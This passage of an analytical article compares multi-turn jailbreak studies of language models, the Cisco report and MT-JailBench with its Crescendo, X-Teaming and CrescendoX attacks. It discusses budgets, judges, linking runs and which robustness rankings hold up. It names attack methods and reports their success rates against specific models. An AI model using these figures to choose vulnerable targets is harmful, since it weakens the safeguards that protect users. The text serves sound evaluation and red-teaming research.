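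| Excluded requests | Count them first as failures, then as successes | The paper doesn't give their number |
| Attacker's model, instructions or in-loop judge | None | Always needs a new run |
| Target's version, system prompt or sampling settings | None | Always needs a new run |
| Both budgets smaller than the claim requires | None | Always needs a new run |

Rescoring both studies with a shared judge is the simplest of these repairs. It applies one definition of success to both, but it cannot continue an attack that a lenient in-loop judge ended too early. People also still need to check a sample of the shared judge's verdicts on each target.

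Comparing two results at the smaller of their budgets can reverse which target looks more robust. Suppose one study reports success on 48% of 100 requests within 20 target calls, and another reports 60% of 100 within 50 calls. According to the second study's log, 42 of its 60 successes came within the first 20 calls. At 20 calls, the rates are 48% and 42%, so the second target looks slightly more robust, although a six-point difference on 100 requests could easily be chance.

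This result, like any result for a smaller budget taken from a longer run, is valid only if the attacker did not plan around the longer run's budget. Readers should therefore check whether the attacker's instructions or planning code include that budget.

Other limits are harder to apply by cutting a log short. Suppose one study allowed ten retries per turn and the other allowed three. Once the attacker makes a fourth retry, the ten-retry log no longer shows what would have happened under the three-retry limit, because the attacker would have moved on. X-Teaming plans each turn before the conversation starts, so the first three turns of a five-turn attack do not show how it would use a three-turn limit.

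If a study stored its attack prompts but not the target's replies, others can only partly fix an unfair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test of GCG. Anyone with the stored prompts could run it without repeating the search, but would still have to send hundreds of prompts to the target for each request, because the original team generated a reply only to the last one.

The missing or different settings for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 include the attacker model, its instructions and the requests. Rescoring both studies with the same judge would not remove these differences.

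### Linking the two studies with a new run

The smallest new test is often a linking run, in which a team runs one paper's attacker on a target from the other paper. To compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5, the team could run MT-JailBench's version of Crescendo on GPT-5.4 with the same 159 requests, limits and judge as in the published GPT-5 test. This would take at most 3,180 target calls, and only the target would differ between the two results.

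For a claim about two attacks, the team would instead run the first paper's attack on the second paper's target, using the second paper's requests, budget and outcome judge. In both cases, everything except what is being compared has to come from one paper.

The team also needs to repeat the old test alongside the new one, to check that its set-up reproduces the published one. Suppose Crescendo now succeeds on 26% of requests against GPT-5 and 12% against GPT-5.4. The first figure is close to the published 25.2%, so the set-up probably matches the published one. The 14-point gap is more than three times its standard error, which is good evidence that GPT-5.4 resists this attacker better.

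If the repeated test on GPT-5 gave 40%, the provider might have changed the model, or the team might have configured the attacker differently. The two new results would still be comparable with each other, but the team could not add GPT-5.4's result to the published table of 21 models. If GPT-5 were no longer available, the team could repeat the test on an open-weight model from the same table. This would check the attacker and judge, but it would not show whether GPT-5 had changed.

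A linking run that measures Crescendo's rate on GPT-5.4 would not show how Cisco's other 14 models rank against GPT-5, and a different attacker might reverse the order of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. If the rate differed from Cisco's 24.68%, the run would not show whether the attacker, the requests or the judge caused the difference.

Linking the results in the other direction, by running Cisco's attacker on GPT-5, would need Cisco's help because its report does not contain enough detail for anyone else to rebuild the attacker.

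### Four models that both studies tested

Some targets appear in both studies, which partly links their results without any new calls. The table shows the multi-turn rates from Conley and Chang beside those of three attacks in MT-JailBench.

| Target | Cisco | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.5% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
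| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |

Matching the targets includes checking whether reasoning was on. Cisco's success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.3% with reasoning off, the highest in its study, and 43.5% with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues tested the model with reasoning on, so their result should be compared with the 43.5%. They also had reasoning on for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cisco does not state which mode it used for that model.

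The same model could also behave differently in two studies if the teams reached it through different services. In their announcement of Cisco's public leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that its tests add no guardrails, but that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off.

Cisco's rate is ten points higher than Crescendo's on Gemini and 18 points lower on Claude Sonnet. If Cisco's attacker were simply stronger or weaker, its rates would be higher or lower on all four models. The difference between the two tests depends on the target, so no single correction can convert one study's results into the other's.

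The shared models are little help in converting Cisco's result for GPT-5.4 into a Crescendo success rate. Adjusting Cisco's 24.68% by the largest difference in each direction among those models predicts that Crescendo would succeed between about 14% and about 43% of the time. GPT-5's measured rate of 25.2% falls within that range, so GPT-5.4 could be either more or less robust than GPT-5.

The choice of attack in MT-JailBench matters just as much. On GPT-5, CrescendoX has a success rate of 38.7% and Crescendo 25.2%. A reader who compared Cisco's figure with the CrescendoX result instead of the Crescendo one would think OpenAI had cut the success rate by 14 points.

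These results cannot rank GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Two papers' results cannot be used to rank models if the papers differ in a setting known to change success rates, or leave it out, unless stored records or a linking run can make up for it. A confidence interval does not solve this problem. With about 466 attacks, Cisco's method gives a margin of error of roughly four points for GPT-5.4, and the true margin could be closer to nine if the five attacks on each aim tend to succeed or fail together. The unstated settings could affect the success rate by far more than either margin.

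### The claims that survive

One claim about the four shared models holds across both studies. All four sets of attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. The smallest gap, between Grok and Claude Sonnet under Crescendo, was 19 points, more than three times its standard error. This claim compares models only within each column, so it doesn't depend on comparing one study's percentages with the other's. It covers only these attacks, and it doesn't show which of the two Claude models is more robust or which of the other two is.

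Comparisons within Cisco's study are also more reliable, because Cisco used the same test program and prompts for every model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. An unstated attacker or budget limits how far this result applies, but cannot easily explain the drop if both versions faced the same test. Small differences are less reliable. Five of the models had rates between 12.2% and 13.5%, and their order could easily change in another run.

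The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is weaker, even though both figures come from one report. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% as a ninefold increase. But the first rate is per prompt, while the second is per attack, which may include many calls to the target model. They also do not say that the two tests used the same harmful aims. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate fell from 63.6% in the single-turn test to 28.9% in the multi-turn test, which would be odd if the multi-turn test had only given the attacker more turns on the same requests.

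The safer claim is that the two tests rank models differently. This matters to anyone using Cisco's leaderboard, which weights the tests equally in a combined score. By that formula, GPT-5.4 would score 86 out of 100 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 79, although multi-turn attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.4 as against Nova 2 Lite.

In Cisco's 2025 study, Chang and colleagues report an average multi-turn attack success rate of 64% for eight open-weight models. Cisco's later study reports an average of about 28% for 15 proprietary models. The lower rate would be evidence that proprietary models are safer only if both studies used the same attacker, aims and judge. Cisco instead concludes that both kinds of model are vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

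That conclusion requires a reliable judge, especially for the most robust models, but not matching settings, since each study has to show only that some attacks succeeded. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, at 7.89%. If the judge scored five replies per attack and its errors were independent, an error rate of 1.6% per harmless reply would produce that figure even if no attack had succeeded. Checking a few conversations by hand would settle whether Nova 2 Lite can fail, but not how often it does.
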